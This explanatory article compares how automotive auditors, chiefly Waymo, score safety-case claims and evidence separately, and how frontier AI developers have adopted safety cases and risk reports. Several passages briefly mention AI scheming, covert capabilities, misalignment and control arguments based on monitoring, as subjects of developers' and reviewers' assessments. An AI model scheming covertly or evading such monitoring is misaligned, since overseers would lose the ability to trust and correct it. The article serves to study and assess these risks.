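# Scoring claims and evidence separately in frontier AI safety cases: the automotive method and its limits

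## What is a safety case, and who writes one?

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The company that builds the system usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to put a vehicle on the road. Safety cases are routine in nuclear power, aviation and defence, and developers of self-driving vehicles have adopted them too. Since 2024, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, have begun to write similar documents. In 2025, the self-driving company Waymo published a method for scoring a safety case's claims separately from the evidence behind them, which raises the question of whether auditors could score frontier developers' documents the same way.

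Buhl, Sett and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). The objectives state what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. The arguments explain why it is true, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case is valid. The developer bears the burden of proof, because the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. The conclusion must also be about an outcome, so a developer who shows that its engineers followed a standard or ran the best available tests still has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

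The basic unit of a safety case's argument is the claim, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result or a record, that establishes facts a reader can trust. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Writers divide large claims into sub-claims until each is small enough for a document or a test result to support.

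### From nuclear plants to driverless cars

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that something was safe by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively. The safety case made companies responsible for that assessment. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), Waymo's account of its own approach, notes that industries often did this analysis only after a tragedy, and cites the inquiries into the Piper Alpha oil platform and the space shuttle Columbia.

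Most later writers use the British Ministry of Defence's definition, in which the argument and evidence must make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for safety in a given application and environment. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, repeats this definition almost word for word. Industries including healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted safety cases. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work and that critics say they give false assurance, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

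Carmakers encountered safety cases through their own industry's standards. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) lists two that recommend one: ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics, and ISO/PAS 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For driver assistance, it was enough for manufacturers to collect the documents that such standards call for. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes this as no longer sufficient for automated driving, where someone has to argue how the documents show that the vehicle is safe. International regulation now requires a "safety argumentation" for type approval, the official clearance of a vehicle model.

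### A driving example

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a human driver, at least under defined conditions. The roads, weather, speeds and other conditions that the developer designed it for are its operational design domain (ODD). Waymo's system is at Level 4 on the scale that the engineering society SAE publishes, which means that within its ODD it does all of the driving and also responds when something goes wrong, so nobody on board has to take over.

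No such vehicle can be free of risk, so ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it counts as unreasonable if it is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". That definition leaves a good deal to judgement, so for each hazard developers set an acceptance criterion, a stated test of whether the remaining risk is low enough. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the system that could lead to harm. Favarò and colleagues distinguish hazards in the vehicle's architecture (a blind spot caused by sensor placement), in its driving behaviour (passing too close to a cyclist) and in the service around it (an intruder getting into the car).

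Waymo's collision avoidance testing shows how these pieces are connected. The company compares its ADS with NIEON, a computer model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. The chain below simplifies this example and adds a concrete hazard.

| Element | In the example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The driverless ride-hailing service poses no unreasonable risk within its ODD. |
| Hazard | The ADS responds too late when another car pulls out in front of it. |
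| Acceptance criterion | Across groups of test scenarios and groups of road users, the ADS avoids collisions as well as NIEON or better. |
| Sub-claim 1 | This criterion is a reasonable one. |
| Sub-claim 2 | The testing provides credible evidence that the ADS meets the criterion. |
| Evidence | The test report, with the results for the ADS and for NIEON. |

Both sub-claims have to hold. If nobody has justified NIEON as a benchmark, even flawless test results show only that the ADS beats a model of unknown worth. If the tests are poor, they don't reliably show how the ADS compares with the benchmark, however sound the benchmark is. Even when both sub-claims hold, the chain supports only part of the top claim. The testing covers conflicts that another road user starts while the ADS is working normally, and its results are weaker for the most severe collisions. Waymo needs other methods for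 conflicts that its own vehicle causes and for driving with a failed component. A full safety case therefore contains many such chains, along with an argument that together they cover the whole top claim.

The example also combines two kinds of argument that *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes. A product argument is based on features of the vehicle, such as how often it avoids a crash, while a process argument is based on how people developed and assessed it, such as how the test team picked its scenarios. The crash figures mean little unless the scenarios were well chosen, so the product argument depends on the process argument, and an auditor has to look at both.

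At Waymo, the team that writes the case is led by certified safety experts who are independent of the people who developed or run the test methods. The owners of those methods then check that the team has described the methods correctly, and another independent reviewer looks for bias. All of these people work at Waymo. The writers record their arguments in tables, with one column for limitations and another for counter-arguments and the reasons for rejecting them. Favarò and colleagues added these columns to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to collect only what supports a conclusion already reached.

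### Frontier developers take up the idea

In March 2024 Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed a framework for arguing that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They describe four kinds of argument:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** it could not do so given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
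- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge that it is safe.

They expect developers to lean on inability first and to move down the list as systems grow more powerful.

An inability claim has a chain much like the driving one. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, works out how a user or the model itself might cause the harm. The team designs simpler proxy tasks, such that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. Developers then train the model to do those tasks as well as it can. If it still fails, the test report becomes evidence for the claim, provided that the training brought out what the model can do and the red team thought of the routes an attacker would find.

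The acceptance criteria for frontier AI are quite different from those for cars. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat risk as unacceptable if the probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year. Scenario tests measure avoided collisions directly, but no test of an AI model directly measures such a probability. The sketch instead uses capability "red lines", and the developer must show both that the model stays below them and that staying below them keeps the risk acceptable.

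Frontier AI developers already had safety frameworks, which are published policies on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. A framework applies to all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system and also has to justify the thresholds. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set out a research agenda on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have since written a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities and a sketch of a control argument. Feakins and colleagues object that this work departs from the engineering tradition that the term "safety case" comes from.

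By late 2026 at least four frontier developers had published a safety case or something comparable.

Google DeepMind has published a safety case in the strict sense, on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. The company argues that a model would need considerable stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation to do severe harm by scheming, and that the models tested had not reached the required level of either. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers assessed the case with the rigour that a deployment decision demands and found "important gaps and shortcomings". They attributed the gaps to the state of the field, not to Google DeepMind in particular.

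Anthropic publishes risk reports. When it piloted one on sabotage in 2025, it chose that title to make clear that it was not claiming to have reached a specific, predetermined level of risk, as a safety case would. It prepared another for its model Claude Opus 4.6 and let its technical staff, including an internal Stress-Testing Team, see the passages redacted from the public version. A company-wide series began with the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) is close to a safety case in form, though it isn't called one. It consists of eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. One reads "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

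OpenAI issues safety overviews with its models. The *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, covers the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's framework, and the safeguards added in response. Later that month, OpenAI published guidelines for the documentation it thinks developers should have to produce before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats the safety case as an "aspirational north star", a goal the company has not yet reached.

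Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. In July, Meta (2026) reported that version 1.1 of the model had reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards, and that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" in every domain.

Outsiders have also begun to write such documents. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation group METR assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw written reasoning.

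### What a single verdict leaves out

Most of these documents state their conclusion in a few words. Meta found "acceptable levels of residual risks" in Muse Spark, and OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. That reason appears in the surrounding text but not in the rating itself. A reviewer's verdict can be just as short. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion, but a reader has to go through the review to learn what kind of support is missing.

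The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a disclosure from the August edition that Anthropic's filters against bioweapon misuse were off for exchanges with contractors for eleven months. The kind of failure matters because an auditor who simply marked the claim "filters cover these exchanges" as false would not distinguish Anthropic, which had built filters but wasn't applying them there, from a company that had never built any.

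Safety cases are usually drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that leads from the top claim through sub-claims down to the evidence. The diagram makes a missing branch easy to spot, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that the notation offers limited guidance on judging whether the evidence is any good.

Suppose an auditor rejects sub-claim 2 in the driving example, that the testing provides credible evidence. The developer may never have written down how to choose test scenarios, and now needs to. The test team may have skipped an existing procedure, which is a matter for management. Or the team may have followed the procedure but used a simulator that models braking on wet roads badly, in which case the developer needs better evidence. Waymo's 2025 method scores each of these failures separately, whereas a verdict of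 "not supported" would not distinguish them.

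## How do automotive audits separate a written process from a followed one?

A claim in a safety case usually relies on people carrying out a process. In *Assessing a Safety Case*, Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2025) therefore score the support for each claim twice, once for procedural support, which shows that the developer has specified the process, and once for implementation support, which shows that people followed it. Assessors also score each item of evidence independently of the claim it serves.

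In the driving example, the claim that the testing provides credible evidence relies on a process for choosing scenarios, running them and comparing the results with NIEON. A written test procedure would give this claim procedural support, and records of the test runs, with dates and software versions, would give it implementation support. A procedure doesn't show that anyone followed it, and test records alone don't show whether the team ran the tests it should have.

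Assessors work from the bottom up, whereas the people who write a safety case usually start with the top claim. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024), which covers the equivalent documents for cybersecurity, reports no approach that builds claims from existing evidence. Waymo's assessors start with individual claims and the evidence attached to them, then consider the claims in aggregate. In the cybersecurity workflow, too, assessment starts once the writers have assigned evidence to their claims. If the result is poor, the writers divide a claim further or find more evidence for it.

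Schnelle and colleagues (2026) build on existing auditing practice. Auditors usually check whether a company complies with a standard, but this method is meant to help judge whether a reader should believe the safety case. Its scores are a starting point for the Case Credibility Assessment, Waymo's scheme for judging a whole safety case. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) had already included an implementation check in that scheme, and the newer method checks implementation for each claim. Schnelle and colleagues presented the method at the SAE World Congress in Detroit in April 2026.

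### Who assesses, and when

Waymo uses the scores mainly to decide what to improve, so managers have little to gain from hiding a low one. If the company also used the scores to persuade a regulator, the assessors would have a reason to score generously.

Waymo assesses risk and readiness on an ongoing basis, for example when it begins to drive in a new city or adds a new vehicle platform. Other developers tie their assessments to releases. *Guiding the Industry* (Beuse, 2025) reports that the self-driving truck company Aurora completed a safety case before it launched its driverless service in April 2025, and has done the same for later product releases.

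Separate scores make it easier to see how much of an old assessment still applies after such a change. Suppose Waymo moves into a new city and keeps its written procedure for choosing test scenarios. The procedural support may carry over, but nobody has applied the procedure to the new city's junctions and traffic, so the developer has to establish the implementation support again. A new vehicle platform could undermine both. If engineers move a sensor, the old procedure may leave out scenarios that test the new blind spot, and the old test records describe a different vehicle.

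### One claim, four findings

A developer might claim that "The test scenarios reflect the conflicts that the vehicle is likely to meet in its ODD". This claim might rely on a quarterly review, in which the test team compares its scenarios with recent crash reports from the city and adds any missing types of conflict. An auditor who asks whether the developer has written this process down, and whether the team follows it, has four possible findings.

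| Process | What the auditor finds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Written and followed | An approved procedure and a dated record of every review | None to the process |
| Written but not followed | An approved procedure, but no sign of the last two reviews | Carry out the missed reviews, test the ADS on any scenarios they add, and find out why the team stopped |
| Followed but not written | No procedure, but an engineer's notes from a review every quarter | Write the procedure down and have a second person carry it out |
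| Neither written nor followed | A set of scenarios that the team chose at the start and never revisited | Design a review, write it down, carry it out, and repeat the tests with the new scenarios |

Rewriting a procedure that a team has stopped following helps only if the document caused the problem, for instance because it called for crash reports that the team couldn't obtain. If the team was short of time, it wouldn't read a new version either. The auditor also has to examine past software releases, because every release since the last review was tested with out-of-date scenarios, and some of those releases may still be on the road.

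An engineer who works without a written procedure is harder to audit, even though the vehicle may be as well tested as one with full paperwork. The auditor has no specification to compare the work with, and can say only that the reviews look similar from one quarter to the next. The engineer might have left night-time crashes out of every review, and nothing on paper would show whether that was deliberate. The practice might also end when the engineer changes jobs. A written procedure gives "followed" a definite meaning, so implementation support depends partly on procedural support even though assessors score them separately.

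If the team has neither a written procedure for reviewing its scenarios nor evidence of a review, it needs to write the procedure and update the scenarios. A single update gives no reason to expect another, and a new procedure is untested until the team has used it. Until the team has done both and repeated the tests, the developer should withdraw the claim or narrow it to the conflicts that the original scenarios cover.

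Real findings are often less clear-cut. A team might hold three of its four yearly reviews, or have a procedure that covers city streets but not freeways. Any grading scheme needs a rule for such cases, or two assessors could score the same three reviews differently. Schnelle and colleagues provide detailed scoring tables for claim support, although their abstract doesn't list the levels.

A company can write down a process and follow it faithfully, and the claim can still be false. Crash reports leave out near misses that nobody reported, and a quarterly review may be too slow for a city that is rebuilding its junctions. An auditor who checks only that the process is specified and applied would find nothing wrong. Someone also has to judge whether the process is good, which takes knowledge of traffic as well as auditing.

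### Older versions of the distinction

Automotive auditors were distinguishing written processes from their application long before Waymo published its method. The rules for doing so are in the second part of ISO 26262, on management. In the first edition (ISO, 2011), one annex of that part covered the aim of "confirmation measures", the checks that a developer must arrange on its own safety work. Another gave a sample agenda for assessing items with the most demanding class of safety goal. The second edition is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018).

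ISO 26262 has three main confirmation measures. IQPC, which organises conferences on the standard, describes the confirmation review as a check on whether selected work products, such as design documents, meet the requirements. In a functional safety audit, the auditor evaluates how the developer has implemented the processes its safety work requires. In a functional safety assessment, the assessor judges whether the item, meaning the system under development, achieves functional safety.

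The audit is close to Waymo's implementation score. According to the trade website 42how, the 2018 edition allows an auditor to check whether the developer has met the standard's process-related objectives, and to compare how processes are implemented with the activities the developer has defined. An auditor who works this way needs a definition to start from, and would have the same difficulty with the engineer's unwritten reviews. The assessment has no counterpart in Waymo's two scores because it concerns the safety of the product. A developer could pass the audit and fail the assessment if its staff faithfully followed processes that let a dangerous fault through.

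ISO 26262 also specifies how independent the person checking must be. At the strictest level, that person must come from a different department or organisation, with no shared management, resources or authority to release the product. An employee can therefore do the job if the company has such a department. By that rule, in-house assessors like Waymo's are not unusual in the car industry.

Automotive SPICE, a scheme that carmakes use to judge how well their suppliers develop software and systems, more closely resembles Waymo's pair of scores. Assessors separately rate process definition (whether the organisation maintains a standard process) and process deployment (whether its projects use it). A supplier that documents its process well but doesn't follow it in its projects would therefore do well on definition and badly on deployment.

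Companies that have to satisfy both Automotive SPICE and ISO 26262 can't simply merge the results. intacs' *Crossing the bridge between Automotive SPICE® Assessments and Functional Safety Audits* (2025) comes from a working group that wants to help project teams and assessors cover both efficiently. It compares three exercises, the Automotive SPICE assessment, the ISO 26262 audit and the ISO 26262 assessment, looking at their purpose, scope and motivation, how assessors conduct them, and what happens afterwards. The word "assessment" is easy to misread because it means a judgement of processes in Automotive SPICE and a judgement of the safety that the product achieves in ISO 26262.

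Under UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, a manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, which covers how it finds and handles threats. The authorities then check each vehicle type before approving it, since a company may have a sound system and still fail to apply it to a particular model.

HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) suggests a similar mixture of management and vehicle evidence for low-speed automated vehicles, but in a single document. The developer would send the regulator a safety case report with evidence about the vehicles and their operation, the safety analysis, the tests and the safety management systems. The developer would also have to argue that all of this together makes the vehicle type acceptably safe.

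These precedents make different distinctions. Automotive SPICE and Waymo both separate having a process from using it, while ISO 26262 also separates using a process from achieving a safe product. UN Regulation 155 assesses the company separately from the vehicle type. When an auditor reports that a developer has passed, readers need to know which of these things the auditor assessed.

### A best practice for assessing claims

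Until recently, assessors of driverless vehicles had no guidance of this sort specific to the claims in a safety case. On 14 October 2025 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a 21-page best practice intended to make assessments structured, transparent and repeatable (AVSC, 2025). It sets out principles, assessment criteria and examples to help reviewers find gaps and evaluate uncertainties. The consortium asks reviewers to consider whether the arguments are credible, well supported and consistent with the expectations of industry and regulators. The best practice applies to vehicles built to be driven only by an automated driving system (ADS).

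The best practice concentrates on the lowest-level claims, which Beuse describes as "detailed, testable statements". In the driving example, an assessor can check that the team reviewed its scenarios in March, but nobody can directly check that the ride-hailing service poses no unreasonable risk. Reviewers who look only at the lowest-level claims can miss omissions. A safety case could have excellent support for every low-level claim about collisions with cars and still leave out cyclists, and a reviewer would find the omission only by looking at how the writers divided the higher-level claims.

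Developers can use the guidance with Goal Structuring Notation or with the main alternative, which sets out claims, arguments and evidence. This should make it easier to compare companies. In *Substantiating Safety*, a PAVEcast episode about the document, the consortium's director called for more consistency in how the industry evaluates and discusses safety.

Beuse calls the best practice "a standard we meet and exceed", but Aurora is a poor judge of that because it helped write the standard. Developers' involvement is useful because they know best which claims are hard to support. But it also means that a developer who follows the guidance has met the expectations of its own industry, which may be lower than those of a regulator or other road users.

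*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) describes another structured process for judging the quality of evidence, which Wagner has used on safety cases from several developers. The assessor traces each case to industry standards and looks for gaps while development is still under way, when a missing procedure is easier to add than it would be just before launch.

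### What TÜV SÜD checked at Waymo

In November 2025 Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme. The remote assistance programme lets Waymo's vehicles request more information from a human about an unusual situation. The two audits took several months, and Waymo says that no other autonomous driving company has completed both.

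For the safety case programme, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policy documents on creating claims, identifying evidence, and putting the process into operation and managing it. They also checked whether staff applied these policies consistently, partly through multiple interviews with Waymo's team. Waymo reports that the programme follows all the guidance in the AVSC best practice and satisfies the requirements of ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases, which include safety cases.

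TÜV SÜD's director of mobility, Bijoy Bhaskaran, praised "procedural rigor and implementation evidence", terms very close to those of Schnelle and colleagues. But Waymo names only the best practice and the ISO standard as the criteria for this audit. It doesn't say that the auditors used its scoring tables or saw its own assessors' scores.

Interviews are a fairly weak way to find out whether people follow a procedure, because employees may describe what they are supposed to do or recall only the time it went to plan. Records made at the time are more reliable, and watching the work is better still. For remote assistance, the auditors spent several days on site observing operations. Waymo mentions no such visit for the safety case programme, where there is less to watch because most of the work is writing and reviewing documents. The announcement also doesn't give the number of interviews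 or list any shortcomings, so a reader can't tell how thorough the audit was or whether Waymo had to fix anything before it passed.

Waymo announced the result within weeks of the best practice's publication, after an audit that had lasted several months. Unless the auditors had an early version, they must have done some of the work without the final text.

TÜV SÜD judged a programme and did not certify that Waymo's vehicles are safe. The auditors could confirm that Waymo has a policy for finding evidence and that its staff apply it, but this doesn't establish that the ADS brakes in time when another car pulls out. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, similarly described the purpose as verifying that the company's "methods and processes" are robust and credible. The announcement's closing claim that the audit verifies "over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence"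 is too broad for a review of policies and how staff apply them to support.

Other certifiers also certify processes separately from products. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) completed its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI-based systems in vehicles. The certificate covers the management processes of a research and development centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng, but not Dongfeng's cars. TÜV Rheinland offers product certification as a separate service.

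TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo's remote assistance programme followed the industry's best practice on when and how to use such help, but this did not establish whether the service could cope with a surge of requests from hundreds of vehicles. On 20 December 2025, the month after Waymo announced the audits, 829 of its vehicles operated for some time between noon and 11 p.m. in an area of San Francisco affected by a power cut. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo said that its vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote assistance that it is safe to go. The company called the circumstances "a novel challenge" for its fleet. To assess the service's capacity in such conditions, an auditor would have needed a test under that load or records from a similar day.

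## Why does evidence get its own score, and how do the scores combine?

An assessor can find a written process and records supporting a claim without noticing that one record is a draft or describes software the company has since replaced. Schnelle and colleagues therefore give each item of evidence its own score, called its evidence status. Their method builds on Waymo's 2023 Case Credibility Assessment (CCA), which already checked the argument and the evidence separately.

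### The Case Credibility Assessment

Waymo devised the CCA before it had a formal safety case, and used it to decide how to structure the case. Favarò and colleagues had found that standards and researchers often called for a credible safety case, but nobody had agreed on how to establish credibility. The CCA has separate checks for the argument, the evidence and implementation.

Assessors check the argument from the top down. They first ask whether each acceptance criterion is reasonable, meaning that the developer chose a suitable measure and can justify the target. In the driving example, they would ask why the developer should count avoided collisions and why NIEON, the model of an attentive driver, is the right benchmark. They then consider all the criteria together, looking for fallacies and asking whether meeting every criterion would establish the top claim. A case with a sensible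 criterion for every type of collision would still fail if no criterion covered driving with a broken sensor.

Wagner also assesses the argument and the evidence in separate stages, but checks the argument by tracing it to safety cases that others have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case. This comparison should quickly reveal a missing branch, as long as the earlier writers thought of it.

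The evidence check runs from the bottom up, starting with the methods that produce the evidence, and has two components, confidence and coverage. Confidence depends on technical rigour (the quality of the engineering behind a result) and procedural rigour (how mature the process is and how consistently staff carry it out). Coverage depends on whether an analysis includes everything necessary and nothing else, and whether its contents represent the conditions the claim is about. Ten thousand careful simulations of daytime traffic could score high on confidence but low on coverage for a taxi service that runs all night.

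The implementation check is continuous. Waymo uses internal audits, self-assessments and lessons from operating its fleet to check whether the company still works the way its safety case describes. It feeds the results back into its training and written procedures.

Waymo's terms changed between the two documents. Procedural rigour in the CCA includes how consistently staff carry out a process, which the 2025 method would count towards implementation support. A company with excellent written procedures that staff don't follow would therefore have good procedural support but poor procedural rigour.

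Even a perfect result would not show that the vehicle is safe. Favarò and colleagues warn that the quality of an argument doesn't establish whether the ADS is good or bad, since it may reflect only how well the authors communicate. They are more concerned about arguments that lack support or no longer match the service on the road, because those may point to wider problems in the company.

### What evidence status adds

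Diemert and Weber (2026) observe in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* that many of the checks used to score evidence are yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone approved a document, and take a few seconds. Others require a long review and discussions with several people.

A separate score for evidence is useful because evidence can fail to support a claim in different ways. Suppose a developer claims that its vehicles brake safely in rain. The test team attaches a careful, current and approved report on braking, but all the tests took place on dry roads. The report is sound but irrelevant to this claim, so the developer should keep it for the other claims it supports and find or produce one about rain. If the team instead attaches a report on rain from two software releases ago, the report is relevant but out of date, and the team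 has to repeat the tests. If an assessor recorded only that the claim had weak support, the team would have to work out which problem it had.

Several claims may also rely on the same piece of evidence. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that assembles a safety case for a small remote-controlled car and reuses evidence wherever it can. In their example, evidence about the camera supports both obstacle detection and lane detection. If engineers replaced the camera, an assessor with a separate evidence score could update that score once and then look up every claim that depends on it. With claim scores alone, the assessor would have to remember which claims relied on the camera.

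An evidence score that covered only approval, dates and version numbers would miss the most serious faults. A report with all of these in order could still come from a simulator that models wet-road braking badly. The score also has to cover technical rigour, so at least one assessor must understand how the simulator works.

### A worked example

The scale and scores in this example are illustrative and don't come from Waymo. A score of 0 means no support, 1 means major gaps, 2 means minor gaps, and 3 means the assessor found no gaps.

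A developer claims that every software release passes collision testing before managers approve it. As evidence, it attaches its test procedure and its latest test report. It made five releases in the period under review but can produce test records for only two.

| What the assessor scores | Score | Reason | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural support | 3 | The procedure requires a test before every approval | None |
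| Implementation support | 1 | Records exist for two of the five releases | Find the other three records, or establish that there were no tests |
| Evidence status of the procedure | 3 | The document is current and approved | None |
| Evidence status of the test report | 1 | A later release has superseded the software in the report | Produce a report on the current release |

These scores average 2, which would mean minor gaps, although no item has a minor gap. Another developer might score 2 in every row because of a few unsigned pages and one late record. That developer could fix its records in an afternoon, while the first may have untested software on the road, yet both would have the same average.

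The team may have tested the three releases with missing records and lost the paperwork. Managers may also have approved those releases without a test. In that case the claim is false, and no later test can make it true, because the claim is about what happened before approval. The developer would have to test the software that is still in use, narrow the claim to the releases it can account for, and find out how the others were approved.

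Averaging also rewards padding. If the developer attached five more approved policies, each with an evidence status of 3, the average would rise from 2 to about 2.6 without anyone running a test. Averaging also counts one failure twice, since the current release is one of those with no record, and that same gap makes the latest report out of date.

### Combining sub-claims

The same problem is worse higher up the safety case, where an assessor combines many sub-claims. Suppose a claim about collisions has twelve sub-claims, one for each type of crash. Eleven score 3 and one scores 0. The average is 2.75, which looks close to perfect even if the zero is for the most severe crashes, such as hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

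The table below compares this case with two others. In the second, the zero is for scrapes in car parks. In the third, every sub-claim scores 2. The weighted average gives the most severe type of crash ten times the weight of each other type.

| Method | Zero for severe crashes | Zero for parking scrapes | All twelve at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 2 |
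| Average weighted by severity | 1.57 | 2.86 | 2.00 |
| Profile with no total | Eleven 3s and a 0 for severe crashes | Eleven 3s and a 0 for parking scrapes | Twelve 2s |

A plain average gives the first two cases the same score and ranks both above the third. It also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as the step from 2 to 3. The scores put claims in order, but nobody has shown that the steps are equal. If going from no tests to some tests matters far more than going from good records to perfect ones, the average is meaningless.

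Taking the minimum avoids that assumption and prevents strong sub-claims from hiding a weak one, which suits a claim that needs all of its sub-claims to hold. But the minimum can't distinguish the first two cases either, and it shows managers little of the progress made. A developer that started with twelve zeros and raised eleven of them would still have a score of 0. Assessors may also become reluctant to give a low score when they know that a single one will lower the score of the whole claim.

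Of the three totals, only the severity-weighted one distinguishes a gap in pedestrian safety from a gap in parking, but the result depends heavily on the weight. If the weight is 10, the case with no support on severe crashes scores lower than the case with minor gaps everywhere, but if the weight is 5, it scores higher, at 2.06. The order changes at a weight of 5.5. Someone has to justify choosing 10 over 5, and a developer under pressure to launch has an obvious reason to prefer 5. Even with a large weight, good results on parking can still offset the lack of any on pedestrians.

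A profile keeps all the information but can become too long to use. The six published arguments that Diemert and Weber used to calibrate their analysis average 144 claims and 110 items of evidence. Waymo's scheme gives each claim two scores and each item of evidence one, so a case of that size would need 398 scores, too many for an executive to read before a launch. A developer can shorten the list with a rule set in advance, for instance that no vehicle launches while any sub-claim about severe crashes scores below 2, and that managers see every score of 0 or 1. Such a rule applies the minimum where a gap could kill someone and leaves the rest as a list of repairs. This seems the best option for Waymo's purpose of deciding what to improve.

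Different steps of an argument may also need different rules for combining scores. The tool by Ramakrishna and colleagues passes up the lowest score where a claim needs all of its sub-claims, as when a vehicle needs both its brakes and its steering. It passes up the highest score where any one sub-claim would do, as when either of two independent sensors can detect a pedestrian. In Certus, a method by Diemert and Weber, the user picks a rule for each step, such as the minimum or an approximate average. The user also describes belief in words, on a nine-level scale from "reject" through "uncertain" to "certain".

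### Confidence as a number

Many researchers have wanted something more exact than a grade, so they try to calculate confidence, the degree to which a reader should believe the top claim. Confidence is different from the risk that the claim describes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20, a listener can be 95% confident in the next one. Similarly, a developer could claim that crashes are very rare, and a reader could have 60% confidence in that claim.

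One family of methods turns the safety case into a Bayesian network, which uses the laws of probability to carry belief from the evidence up to the top claim. Another is based on Dempster-Shafer theory, which typically divides confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty (*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 2024). On the 0 to 3 scale, a score of 0 for severe crashes could mean that nobody tested them or that the vehicle failed the test. Dempster-Shafer methods would record the first as uncertainty and the second as disbelief. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) combines the two approaches, using belief theory to define confidence and a Bayesian network to pass it up the argument.

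Ramakrishna and colleagues used evidential reasoning, a relative of the Dempster-Shafer approach, for the laser distance sensor on their remote-controlled car. An expert gave the sensor 0.8 for precision at up to 3 metres, 0.6 at 3 to 6 metres and 0.5 at 6 to 12 metres. Other entries covered the sensor's scan rate and the developers' knowledge of programming, which scored 0.4. The method then combines these attributes into one confidence score for the evidence, using weights the expert chose by intuition. A second expert could therefore reach a different total from the same tests, and the calculation cannot show which is better. The researchers concede that confidence is probably not sufficient to judge whether a safety case is credible.

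Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, takes a simpler route. It requires arguments in which the sub-claims together establish the claim above them, so that the doubt lies in the evidence. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the framework, confidence in the top claim is then the product of the confidence in every claim that rests directly on evidence:

C = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

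A more cautious version adds up the doubts instead:

C = 1 − [(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − cₙ)]

The product assumes that the claims are independent. The sum of doubts gives a lower limit that holds even if they aren't.

Barrett and colleagues applied both formulas to a fragment of an argument that an AI model cannot enable serious cyberattacks. The fragment had only seven components, but each needed about 99.3% confidence to give 95% confidence in the main claim. If each had 95%, the product would be only about 70%. They doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% for a component that involves a judgement about the future, and they expect a full safety case to be even harder.

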